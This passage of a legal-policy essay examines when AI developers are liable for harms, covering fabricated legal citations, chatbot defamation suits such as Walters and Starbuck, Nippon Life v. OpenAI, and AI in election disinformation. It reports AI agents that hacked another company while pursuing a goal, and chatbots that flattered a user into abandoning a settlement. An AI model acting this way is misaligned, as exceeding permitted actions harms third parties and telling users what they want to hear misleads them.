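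The paradox also applies much better to malfunction than to misuse. The snow and the tungsten are mistakes that nobody wanted, and finding them in advance takes skilled work. Misuse comes from greed, spite, lust and political ambition, which people understand very well. A developer can expect, without studying the inside of its model, that some men will use an image generator to make fake nude images of women they know. Harm is therefore easiest to foresee when the user is most to blame, which is one reason the dispute persists.

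### Familiar harms in unfamiliar forms

Courts have long dealt with accidents that were foreseeable in general but bizarre in detail. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh had left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy took one of the lamps, it fell into the hole, and an explosion that nobody could have predicted burned him badly. The House of Lords held that he could recover damages because a child playing with a lamp might well burn himself, even though these burns came about in an unexpected way.

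American law follows much the same rule, even when someone else does the harm deliberately. If a defendant's conduct was careless because it created a danger that a third person would commit a crime, that crime does not excuse the defendant. This weakens the argument that a user's free choice always breaks the causal link between the developer and the harm, though a court must first accept that the developer had a duty to guard against that user.

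It is hard to decide how broadly to describe the harm. A year after *Hughes*, the English Court of Appeal heard *Doughty v Turner*, in which a lid slid into a vat of very hot liquid. It caused no harmful splash, though one would have been foreseeable. A minute or two later, an unknown chemical reaction made the liquid erupt, and it burned a man standing nearby. He lost his case, although the court could easily have described his injury as a burn from hot liquid.

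The same thing could happen with the voice actors whose voices were cloned. A plaintiff's lawyer would call their case harassment by imitation, which any maker of voice software should expect, while the defence would call it the publication of a private address, which has little to do with voices. Apart from any question of admitting fault, an acceptable use policy may be useful here because, if the developer has already described the harm in it, the court has a description that neither side invented for the trial.

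Developers sometimes admit that misuse surprised them. In *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* (2022), OpenAI said it had prepared for people to use GPT-3 to produce misleading political content. It then caught hundreds of people misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. It had not anticipated some of these uses and had not expected others to be so common. A court would probably call spam and racism familiar kinds of harm, so the surprise would be a poor defence. But the surprise mattered in practice, because OpenAI had designed its early safeguards mainly for other problems.

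A second admission concerned a lawful use. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable. It wrote afterwards that it had not fully recognised how many people now asked the chatbot for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. A developer might persuade a court that it could not have expected this use in 2023, but it could not make that argument about a model released after OpenAI published this admission.

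## Legal drafting and who should catch its errors

Developers can easily foresee that people will use their models for legal drafting, and nobody means any harm by it. A lawyer who asks a model for a brief wants an accurate one, and so does the developer. But if the brief cites a case that does not exist, the client's argument may fail, the other side pays its lawyers to search for the case, and the judge loses time. Most of the people whom American courts have caught citing invented cases are not lawyers. This weakens what seems a good argument for leaving the developer out, which is that courts already make the lawyer who signs a brief responsible for its contents.

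### What AI adds to legal work

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz ran the first randomised trial of AI help with legal analysis, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They gave law students realistic tasks, let some of them use GPT-4, timed them all, and graded the work without knowing who had used GPT-4. It made the students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly, and only on some tasks.

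Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, got better results from two tools released in 2024: o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before it answers, and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources and bases its answer on them. They gave six assignments to 127 law students in Minnesota and Michigan. Each student did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, arranged at random.

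According to LawSites' *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025), o1-preview raised work quality by about 10% to 28% on four of the six assignments, and Vincent raised it by 8% to 15%. Students also finished five of the six in less time, by 12% to 28% with o1-preview and 14% to 37% with Vincent. These gains compound, so if quality rises by 20% and time falls by 25%, quality per hour rises by 60%.

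The tools improved clarity and organisation more reliably than accuracy, and they did not improve the trial's only contract, a non-disclosure agreement. Work done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations, while work done with Vincent contained three, about as many as the students produced without AI.

Some lawyers fear that AI will weaken the judgement they need to check it. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a newer trial that gives them some reassurance. About 100 students extracted a legal rule from five sources, and those who used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did it 50% to 70% better. All the students then applied the rule to new facts without AI, and the group that had used AI earlier still did better.

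Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise a memo with AI. Many weak memos improved, but some strong ones got worse. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* reports the researchers' advice to avoid using AI when tired or short of time, which is when many lawyers are most tempted to use it.

The trials tested students on well-defined assignments, and they can't show how years of relying on AI would affect a lawyer. But newer models also compare well with experts. In Salinas (2026), law professors choosing between pairs of answers preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro's to a human instructor's about 76% of the time. A liability rule that made developers withdraw from legal work would therefore take away a useful tool.

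### How a model invents a case

A legal citation has a rigid form: two names, a volume number, the abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page and a year. A model trained on thousands of citations can easily produce another that looks right. Unless the software looks the case up, nothing checks that it exists, and training tends to reward a plausible guess over an admission of ignorance. Lawyers usually ask for a case that supports a particular point, which can make the problem worse because the model may invent one that fits.

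The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in New York. When the airline asked the court to dismiss the claim, the passenger's lawyers, whose research subscription gave them little access to federal cases, used ChatGPT to find precedents. Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that they cited at least six cases that did not exist. When the airline and the judge questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

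In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He punished them largely because he found that they had acted in bad faith after others raised the problem.

Robert (2026) reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin's database had reached 2,334 cases worldwide. The legal data company Vaquill analysed the 1,492 American entries that were in the database in October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Entries involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

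The overall number of cases may now be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he attributes the fall mainly to better models. Some of it may disappear as he finds more decisions. He told Robert that he does not think there are many cases, all things considered.

His database includes only filings that a court noticed and discussed, so it cannot show how often lawyers file invented citations. Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) summarises an attempt to measure this directly, using millions of filings from 2015 to 2025. About 6% of citations were defective in every year, including those before ChatGPT, with no recent jump.

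This shows that people also make mistakes, but it is weak evidence that invented cases are rare. If one citation in a thousand were now invented, the share of defective citations would rise only from 6% to 6.1%. Many of the human errors are also less serious, since a reader can often find the right case despite a wrong page number. Sobel, Liu and Park conclude that courts should judge a bad citation the same way whether a person or a machine produced it.

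### Better tools, subtler errors

Companies that sell research tools to lawyers tried to solve the problem by having the software look up real cases before answering, and some advertised the results as free of hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2025) tested several of these products in 2024 and found error rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it, so the rates include much more than invented cases. The rates are also for older versions of the products, which the companies have since rebuilt on better models.

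Newer tests cover different mistakes. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes research by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, on AI-written briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded a point the client did not need to give up, dropped a good argument from an earlier filing, or relied on a decision a court had since set aside. The cases in these briefs were real, and the errors could pass for ordinary legal writing.

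Crude errors also persist. Vaquill could identify the tool an American lawyer had used in 117 entries. About 57 of these mentioned ChatGPT or one of its models, but 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. In April 2026 a federal appeals court warned that errors remain a risk even with tools from trusted companies. The lawyer in that case had used CoCounsel, from the owner of the legal database Westlaw. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who believed that her AI tool was connected to Westlaw and checked its own citations. The tool was not connected to Westlaw and did not check its citations, and invented cases appeared in eight filings.

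### The lawyer's duty to check

American courts have consistently held the lawyer responsible. Under federal court rules, a lawyer's signature certifies that the legal arguments in a filing have a proper basis. The American Bar Association's guidance on generative AI lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task, but leaves the checking to the lawyer.

This result is also sensible for invented cases, because anyone can look up a citation in about a minute on CourtListener, the Free Law Project's free database. A lawyer who skips the search is clearly careless under Learned Hand's test, since almost any estimate of the harm outweighs a minute's work.

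The penalties vary widely. Vaquill found that courts had imposed a professional sanction, such as a suspension, in 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. Among entries that listed a sum of money, the median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000, though some of these sums were for the other side's legal costs. Several judges said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had admitted the problem promptly. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge barred a lawyer from continuing to represent his clients and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

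Opponents and courts bear much of the remaining burden. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a New York judge who complained of wasted time and money for both the court and those appearing before it. Clients may suffer too, though some have won anyway because they were right about the law. A client who loses because of a lawyer's carelessness can sue for malpractice, and many lawyers have insurance against such claims.

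In American law, a manufacturer that properly warns doctors about a prescription drug usually has no duty to warn each patient, because a trained person decides whether the patient should take it. A developer could argue that a lawyer plays the same part. But the rule concerns only the duty to warn and does not excuse a defective drug. It also protects the manufacturer only if the warning was adequate, so it probably wouldn't protect a developer that told lawyers its tool doesn't hallucinate.

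The argument from the lawyer's duty also gets weaker as models get better. A lawyer can discover in a minute that a case does not exist, but has to read a real case to learn whether it supports the argument. If AI saves two hours on a brief that cites 12 cases, and each takes ten minutes to read, reading them all uses up the time saved. A lawyer who had done the research herself would already have read them, but one whose firm bought the tool to save time has a reason not to. She is still legally responsible, but it is less clear that she can prevent the error with less effort than the developer.

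### People without a lawyer

People who represent themselves have no such professional to catch mistakes. Courts expect them to check their citations too, although judges sometimes give them another chance. Thomson Reuters describes a defendant who was offered a chance to correct her filing but instead insisted that the court had wrongly assumed her citations came from AI. She lost her motion. Charlotin reports that in May 2026 a Florida appeals court barred one litigant from filing anything more except through a lawyer. For someone who cannot afford a lawyer, that comes close to losing access to the court. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), calls it a scandal that AI tools have "betrayed" so many people in this position.

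The view that users should answer for harm depends on the user knowing something that the developer does not. It suits lawyers, who know the case and the law. It works less well for the users who most need legal help from a model, because they are the least able to tell when it is wrong. A tenant fighting an eviction, for example, knows the facts of her case better than any developer, but she probably does not know that a chatbot can invent a precedent, or what an invented one looks like.

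That difference matters less for errors users can find without legal training, such as citations to cases that don't exist. If a developer warned users clearly about these errors and linked to a free case database, users would bear a fair share of the responsibility for missing them. But a warning can't teach a tenant to notice that her brief concedes the point that would have won her case, so she would need a lawyer to check it.

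If she loses the case because of bad advice, she will also struggle to recover a purely financial loss from the developer, and she has no lawyer to sue for malpractice.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

These gaps may help explain the unusual claims in the best-known attempt to make a developer pay for a chatbot's legal work. The plaintiff, an insurance company, is a user's opponent rather than a disappointed user. In its complaint against OpenAI, Nippon (2026) alleges that ChatGPT gave legal help without a licence, induced a woman to break a settlement, and helped her abuse the legal process.

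*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) sets out Nippon Life's account. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024. A year later, her lawyer told her she could not reopen it. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and ChatGPT agreed he had. She dismissed her lawyers and used the chatbot to write a motion to reopen the case, which the court denied. More than 60 filings followed across two lawsuits, and they contained one fabricated citation. Nippon is seeking $300,000 for the cost of responding and $10 million in punitive damages.

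In May 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law. It called ChatGPT a helpful tool that "advances access to justice", but also argued that a program which predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent that some of Nippon's claims require. Kalish thinks these two positions conflict, but they conflict less than he suggests, since a law book can also be useful without intending anything. However, the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and Nippon replies that the company is responsible for its tool and knew about the conversations through its own monitoring.

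Nippon also cites OpenAI's account of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company. OpenAI wrote that the agents were "hyperfocused" on a goal and went to extreme lengths to reach it, which does not sound much like mere word prediction. But a model's pursuit of goals in a security test is poor evidence that OpenAI wanted Dela Torre to break her settlement.

The licensing claim depends less on anyone's intentions. Illinois lets people represent themselves but bars unlicensed friends from doing legal work for them. Kalish thinks the claim would clearly succeed if a friend had given Dela Torre the same help. But Nippon relies on a nineteenth-century statute about unlicensed individuals rather than a 1917 law that bars corporations from providing legal services and seems to fit OpenAI better. The case was still pending in October 2026. That month, according to Law360's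 *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy made a similar argument in California, alleging that ChatGPT had in effect practised medicine when it planned how she should reduce her medication.

### Licensing rules and access to help

When Nippon sued, New York's legislature was advancing a bill that would stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. That right would suit the misled tenant much better than a claim like Nippon's, which compensates her opponent.

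Such rules could take legal help away from people who have no other source of it. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people representing themselves. To protect itself from licensing laws, a developer can train its model to answer legal questions with advice to see a lawyer, which is useless to someone who cannot pay for one. These laws have long protected lawyers from competition as well as clients from bad advice. Even Charlotin, who has catalogued more of these failures than almost anyone, told Ochsner in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that AI has boosted access to justice.

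The trials only partly support this objection, because law students can judge a draft better than most litigants can. But without a chatbot, many of these litigants would have no help at all, and a somewhat unreliable assistant may well be better than that.

Texas dealt with a simpler version of this problem in 1999. A federal court ruled that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for filling in legal forms, amounted to practising law without a licence. Within months the state legislature changed the law to permit such programs if they carried a clear notice that they were no substitute for a lawyer's advice. This was reasonable for a program that produced the same forms for everyone, but a notice does less to protect someone whose chatbot discusses her own case and tells her that her lawyer is wrong.

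Developers could also make their models more accurate without making them refuse more requests. The Free Law Project offers software that compares the citations in a document with more than 18 million real ones, and a developer could run a similar check before showing the user an answer. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, consider automatic checking as a way to help courts. Because so many citations written by people are also defective, a court would do better to warn the filer than to reject the document automatically.

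A citation checker would have done little to help Dela Torre. According to Nippon, her main mistake was believing she could reopen a case she had settled, after a licensed lawyer had told her she could not. That is a reason to hold her responsible. But ChatGPT's answers had supported what she wanted to believe, and a developer can test for a tendency to agree with users much more easily than a user can detect it in a single conversation.

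## False statements about public figures and whose words they are

Nobody signs a chatbot's answer to take responsibility for its contents, as a lawyer does with a court brief. If someone asks a model about a politician and the answer describes a crime that never took place, the user did not write the accusation and probably did not want it. The developer's staff did not write it either, and they may never see it. A court could treat the words as the developer's, the user's or nobody's, and in the last case the politician would have no one to sue.

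### Why models invent accusations

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and three colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, traces the problem to both stages of training. In pre-training, a model can learn spelling from recurring patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. The fact must appear in its training data, preferably many times. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the data gives a good estimate of how many the model has missed. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

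Models can also get a person's legal history wrong. Henderson and colleagues point out that a model can answer accurately about Richard Nixon's misconduct because so many documents describe it. For someone who appears in few documents, the model makes a statistical best guess. That guess reads like a true report and may include invented quotations attributed to real newspapers.

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing always scores better on average. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score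 for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points. A developer could set a much higher threshold for accusations of crime than for film trivia. To that extent, false accusations result from how developers score their models, and not just from gaps in the data.

OpenAI has measured such errors with PersonQA, a test of questions about people. In April 2025 it reported that its o3 model hallucinated on 33% of the questions, the smaller o4-mini on 48% and the older o1 on 16%. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a test of four AI assistants on news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers and found major accuracy problems in 20%. Developers have since replaced the models in both tests. Neither test measures how often a model defames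 anyone, since most of the errors would not damage a reputation.

Letting a model search the web helps, but it creates another way to go wrong, which is to merge two people. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* describes a suit that the Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac filed in Ontario in February 2026. He alleges that an AI Overview, the summary that Google's model writes above its search results, confused him with a man who shared his surname and called him a convicted sex offender. He says he found out when a First Nation cancelled his concert. (When a chatbot repeats a false campaign video, by contrast, somebody else made up the lie.)

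### What a defamation claim has to prove

Defamation law protects people's reputations. Its details vary from place to place, but an American plaintiff generally has to prove four things:

1. The defendant made a false statement of fact about the plaintiff that would harm the plaintiff's reputation. An opinion is not enough.
2. The defendant published the statement, which in law means communicating it to at least one other person. An answer to a single user can qualify, but an answer that only the plaintiff saw cannot.
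3. The defendant was at fault.
4. The statement caused damage, although for some serious accusations many states let a court presume it.

Claims over crimes that a model invented are often the easiest to prove against a developer, because the accusations are specific and easily shown to be false. Section 230 is unlikely to block such a claim, since nobody else supplied the words, and the legal scholars in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) agree that it gives no protection here. Most of the argument is about whether the developer was at fault.

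In the United States, a public figure suing for defamation has to prove "actual malice", while a private person usually has to prove only carelessness. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was; spite is not required. The Supreme Court introduced the rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), after an Alabama official sued the newspaper over an advertisement with some minor errors. The Court feared that critics of officials would stay silent if any mistake could ruin them. It later explained that a defendant is reckless if they had serious doubts about the truth of a statement and published it anyway. The plaintiff must prove actual malice with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

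The rule assumes that somebody, such as a reporter or editor at a newspaper, considered the statement before publishing it. A model has no doubts in the legal sense, and nobody at the developer reads an answer before the user does. If courts applied the rule literally, a developer could never defame a public figure as long as its staff avoided finding out what the model produced. This is another instance of Rane's paradox, but here the reward for not looking would come from constitutional law.

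One reason for the rule also applies poorly to models. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court reasoned that public figures need less protection because they can usually get the media to report their side. A politician can answer a newspaper story in front of many of its readers, but she can't answer thousands of differently worded private conversations with a model when she doesn't know who had them.

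People who have sued are often famous enough to count as public figures but obscure enough for a model to guess about. *Large Libel Models*, law professor Eugene Volokh's page at Reason tracking these cases, counts nine claims in American courts by mid-2026. No American court had awarded damages in such a case by late 2025, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*.

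### Disclaimers

Developers' most successful defence so far has been that they warn users about mistakes. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, who wrote for a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit. The summary described it as a claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group, although the lawsuit had nothing to do with him. Riehl soon found that the summary was wrong and did not publish it, but Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

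One of OpenAI's first arguments was that a chatbot's output is not publication. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that the court let the case continue without explaining why. In May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, the court ruled for OpenAI. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), the judge asked how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the summary. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) reports that the warnings that ChatGPT can be inaccurate counted against Walters, as did Riehl's admission that he had not believed the summary.

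Walters had compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …", according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025). The comparison is apt because the law has long held people liable for spreading rumours even when they call them rumours. Volokh similarly argues that a statement can be defamatory even if readers know there is a considerable risk that it is wrong. He cites a warning that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust the models. Readers may therefore take a disclaimer less seriously now than they did in 2023.

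Goldman (2025) observes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if disclaimers are enough, there is no point in bringing these suits. But he considers Walters's case so weak that other courts can learn little from the result. The only known reader of the false claim was a journalist who checked it and rejected it.

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, has much better evidence that people believed what they read. Its suit alleges that an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company for misleading its customers. The overview linked to several sources, none of which contained the claim. According to the complaint, one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive told them the claim was untrue. The company puts its total losses at between $110 million and $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's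 *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because the company seems to have lost real money and not to be a public figure. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court, which Google had wanted to avoid.

Google still relies on disclaimers as a legal defense. Jimmy Keene, whose story inspired the television series *Black Bird*, is suing the company in Illinois because an AI Overview allegedly described him as a murderer serving a life sentence. According to the legal publisher Mealey's, Google argued in January 2026 that, given the disclaimers, ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews conveyed facts.

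The regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), rejected a similar argument in a case brought by two related publishing companies that AI Overviews had associated with scams. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the chance to check a statement does not usually excuse the person who made it. German law already holds newspapers responsible for a misleading front page even when the article inside is accurate, because many people read only the front page. The overviews themselves carried no warning that they might be unreliable. The judges added that a summary would be much less useful if readers had to check every link behind it.

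This seems the better view for a product that companies offer to save time. A disclaimer can still be good evidence of how a particular reader understood an answer, as it was with Riehl, but it is much weaker evidence of how a homeowner who cancels a contract understood one.

### The user's prompt

Developers also argue that the user caused the falsehood, and sometimes this is plainly right. If a man tells a model to write a story in which a senator takes bribes, then posts it as news, he is responsible for the accusation. A user who innocently repeats a model's mistake can also be liable, since the law generally treats someone who repeats a libel as a publisher of it. Riehl avoided this risk by checking the model's output.

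Google has used the argument against Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. Starbuck first sued Meta, whose chatbot falsely placed him at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him to advise it on political bias in its chatbot, according to techyes' *Google robby starbuck defamation lawsuit ai chatbot*, so no court ruled on the claim. That October he sued Google in Delaware for $15 million. Google replied that he had induced hallucinations by misusing tools meant for software developers, and that he had not disclosed his prompts or named anyone who was misled.

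The prompts would show where the accusations came from. A user who asks whether a man has a criminal record has not accused him of anything, so a false "yes" comes from the model. In the Munich case, someone had searched for the publisher's name together with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview then began with a statement that the suspicion had some basis. The court stressed that the complaint was about Google's answer, not the question.

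In July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's suit. Her opinion, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), covers 22 statements that he says Google's AI produced between August and October 2025. They include several allegations of sexual assault, an invented criminal record and a claim that he had shot a man in the leg. Google did not argue that any of them were true.

The ruling is less of a defeat for Google than it sounds, because at this stage a Delaware judge has to accept the plaintiff's allegations and ask only whether he could possibly win. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not claim the chatbot habitually produces falsehoods and then rely on its output as evidence. Judge Adams answered that she could not assume, before seeing any evidence, that this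 output was false. But a chatbot does not normally have access to records of its conversations with other users, and a suspiciously exact number is what one would expect from a hallucination.

Starbuck has better evidence. He says two people approached him about things they had learned from Google's AI. Under Delaware law, he doesn't have to prove that they believed these things, which removes one of the grounds on which Walters lost. His lawyer acknowledged that Starbuck may have trouble identifying the two people.

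### Notice and failure to correct

Walters argued that OpenAI had been reckless because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it hallucinated. The Georgia court required more, and found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer Riehl received would probably be false. This is reasonable, within limits. A newspaper editor who knows that some of tomorrow's stories will contain mistakes is not therefore reckless about each of them.

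A complaint can inform a company that its model is producing false statements. Starbuck says he first alerted Google in December 2023, in a public post that tagged its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but wrote two months later that she had been unable to help and had resigned. His letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first statement he is suing over dates from 14 August.

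Adams held that these facts could support a finding of actual malice. The letters may have described the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible for the AI's output, and those people may have done nothing. American law requires a plaintiff to prove the state of mind of those specific people, and a company's general hostility is not enough. Adams left open whether the company's lawyers count among them. This approach answers the objection that a model has no mind, because a court can examine what employees knew and did after someone told them about the falsehoods.

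Starbuck relies on another supposed confession, in which the chatbot admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory of deliberate bias sensational but would not reject it without evidence. The confession deserves very little weight, because a model can produce a false story about its maker as easily as one about Starbuck.

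Notice of a false statement is harder for a model's developer to act on than for a newspaper. An editor can delete an article from a website, but a developer has no stored article to delete, and the model may make up something different next time. In Starbuck's list, the claim that he took part in the Capitol riot appears four times, while the claim about the shooting appears once, in October. Google would not have learned of the shooting claim from a letter about the riot. It can argue that nobody can know a statement is false before the model generates it.

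That argument is unconvincing when both falsehoods concern the same man, though it would be convincing if the second concerned someone else. A company that has heard repeatedly that its model generates false claims that one man committed crimes has good reason to doubt the next accusation against him. If it doesn't try to fix the problem, a jury could reasonably call that reckless.

Developers can respond to a complaint by blocking the person's name, but this is the crudest remedy. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had exposed a bribery scandal, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had described him as one of the guilty parties. By late 2024 users had noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write his name. A block like this also affects everyone else called Brian Hood. If politicians could get one on request, they could use it to suppress true accusations. A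 better remedy would be to check serious accusations against a source before showing them to the user, and to leave out any that the source does not support.

The Munich court found that Google had failed to compare its summary with the linked pages even after the publishers complained, although it could have done so without contacting the people who ran those pages. The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not handle complaints at that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A similar overview appeared on 10 February, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The text later changed, and a newer version warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company.

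The court attributed the statements to Google because only Google could influence the algorithms that produced the overviews. The overviews organised the material in their own way, offered advice, and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court also observed that the publishers could not have sued the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the accusation. Treating the words as somebody else's would therefore have left the publishers without adequate protection. Vetrugno (2026) remarks in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the case applied an unusual theory of liability to an ordinary falsehood.

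The court did not have to consider Google's state of mind because the publishers sought an injunction, which does not require fault under German law. Under the provisional order, Google must stop making most of the statements the publishers complained about and faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

An order like this may help a politician more than damages would, because it can stop the accusation without anyone having to prove what an engineer knew. It would help Wolf River much less, because the company has already lost the contracts. But as a private company, Wolf River may have to prove only that Google was careless. Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong* reports that Wolf River's executives tried and failed to correct the errors with Google's own tools before they sued.

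## Election disinformation, its effects and whether models can be blamed

When a foreign agency uses a model to invent a scandal about a candidate, the agency is responsible for the lie. To blame the developer as well, one must show that the lie had an effect and that the model made a real difference to it. The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 produced plenty of evidence about what people now make with generative models, but much less about how this material affects voters.

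### Political advertisements

Much of the AI-made material in the campaign came openly from American political groups. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), published on 4 September, counted at least 164 political ads that their sponsors had made or altered with AI, and put spending on them at just under $80 million. The project's first count, published in May in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, found 33 such ads and about $20 million in spending, roughly 1% of the cycle's total spending to that point.

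Republican candidates and groups supporting them sponsored 80% of the ads in the September count, while sponsors on the Democratic side paid for 11%. Of the 164 ads, 69% had no AI disclaimer, up from 52% in May. The project's staff found the ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and looking for suspicious visuals. They call the total an undercount because no federal rule requires a disclaimer. Labelled ads are also easier to find this way, so the true share without a label may be higher than 69%.

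The count covers all known uses of AI, including many that deceive nobody. PolitiFact describes six AI-generated ads in which the group Citizens for Sanity mocked James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. In one, a lifelike Talarico declares that Jesus was a radical feminist while a woman hurries three children past him. Many viewers would take this for satire, but some might think he really said it.

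### Covert operations

Foreign operations are smaller and plainly deceptive. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described an Iranian operation, which the company named Bogus Bylines. Its operators used ChatGPT to invent seven Western journalists and write articles in their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Radio Farda, a Persian-language broadcaster, reports that 12 online outlets in several countries published or republished almost 100 of these articles.

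The network also posted comments on social media that cast Iran as the victim of an aggressive United States and presented Israel as an unreliable ally, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles on news sites* (2026). The comments were mainly about the war with Iran, so the operation is better evidence of how such networks use models than of interference in the midterms.

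Ben Nimmo, who investigates these operations for OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped propagandists write more and translate better but did not put their work in front of readers. The Iranian operation partly overcame this old obstacle by persuading real editors to publish its articles. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, however, and articles on their websites may have had few readers.

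Other operations reached almost nobody. In its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), OpenAI found no evidence that a campaign of Chinese origin had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. The company's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes a batch of AI-written posts in which some drew tens of thousands of views and others drew almost none. This suggests that who posted the text and where mattered more than the model's help with the writing.

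### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated appeared online, falsely accusing Talarico of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before the social network X suspended the account that posted it. The analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblowers. In 2024, the group had spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president.

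The morning after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, asked AI tools whether Talarico had faced accusations of sexual abuse. The chatbots Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot repeated the lie. Google's AI Overview did too, citing sources that didn't mention the matter. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, describes the test in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

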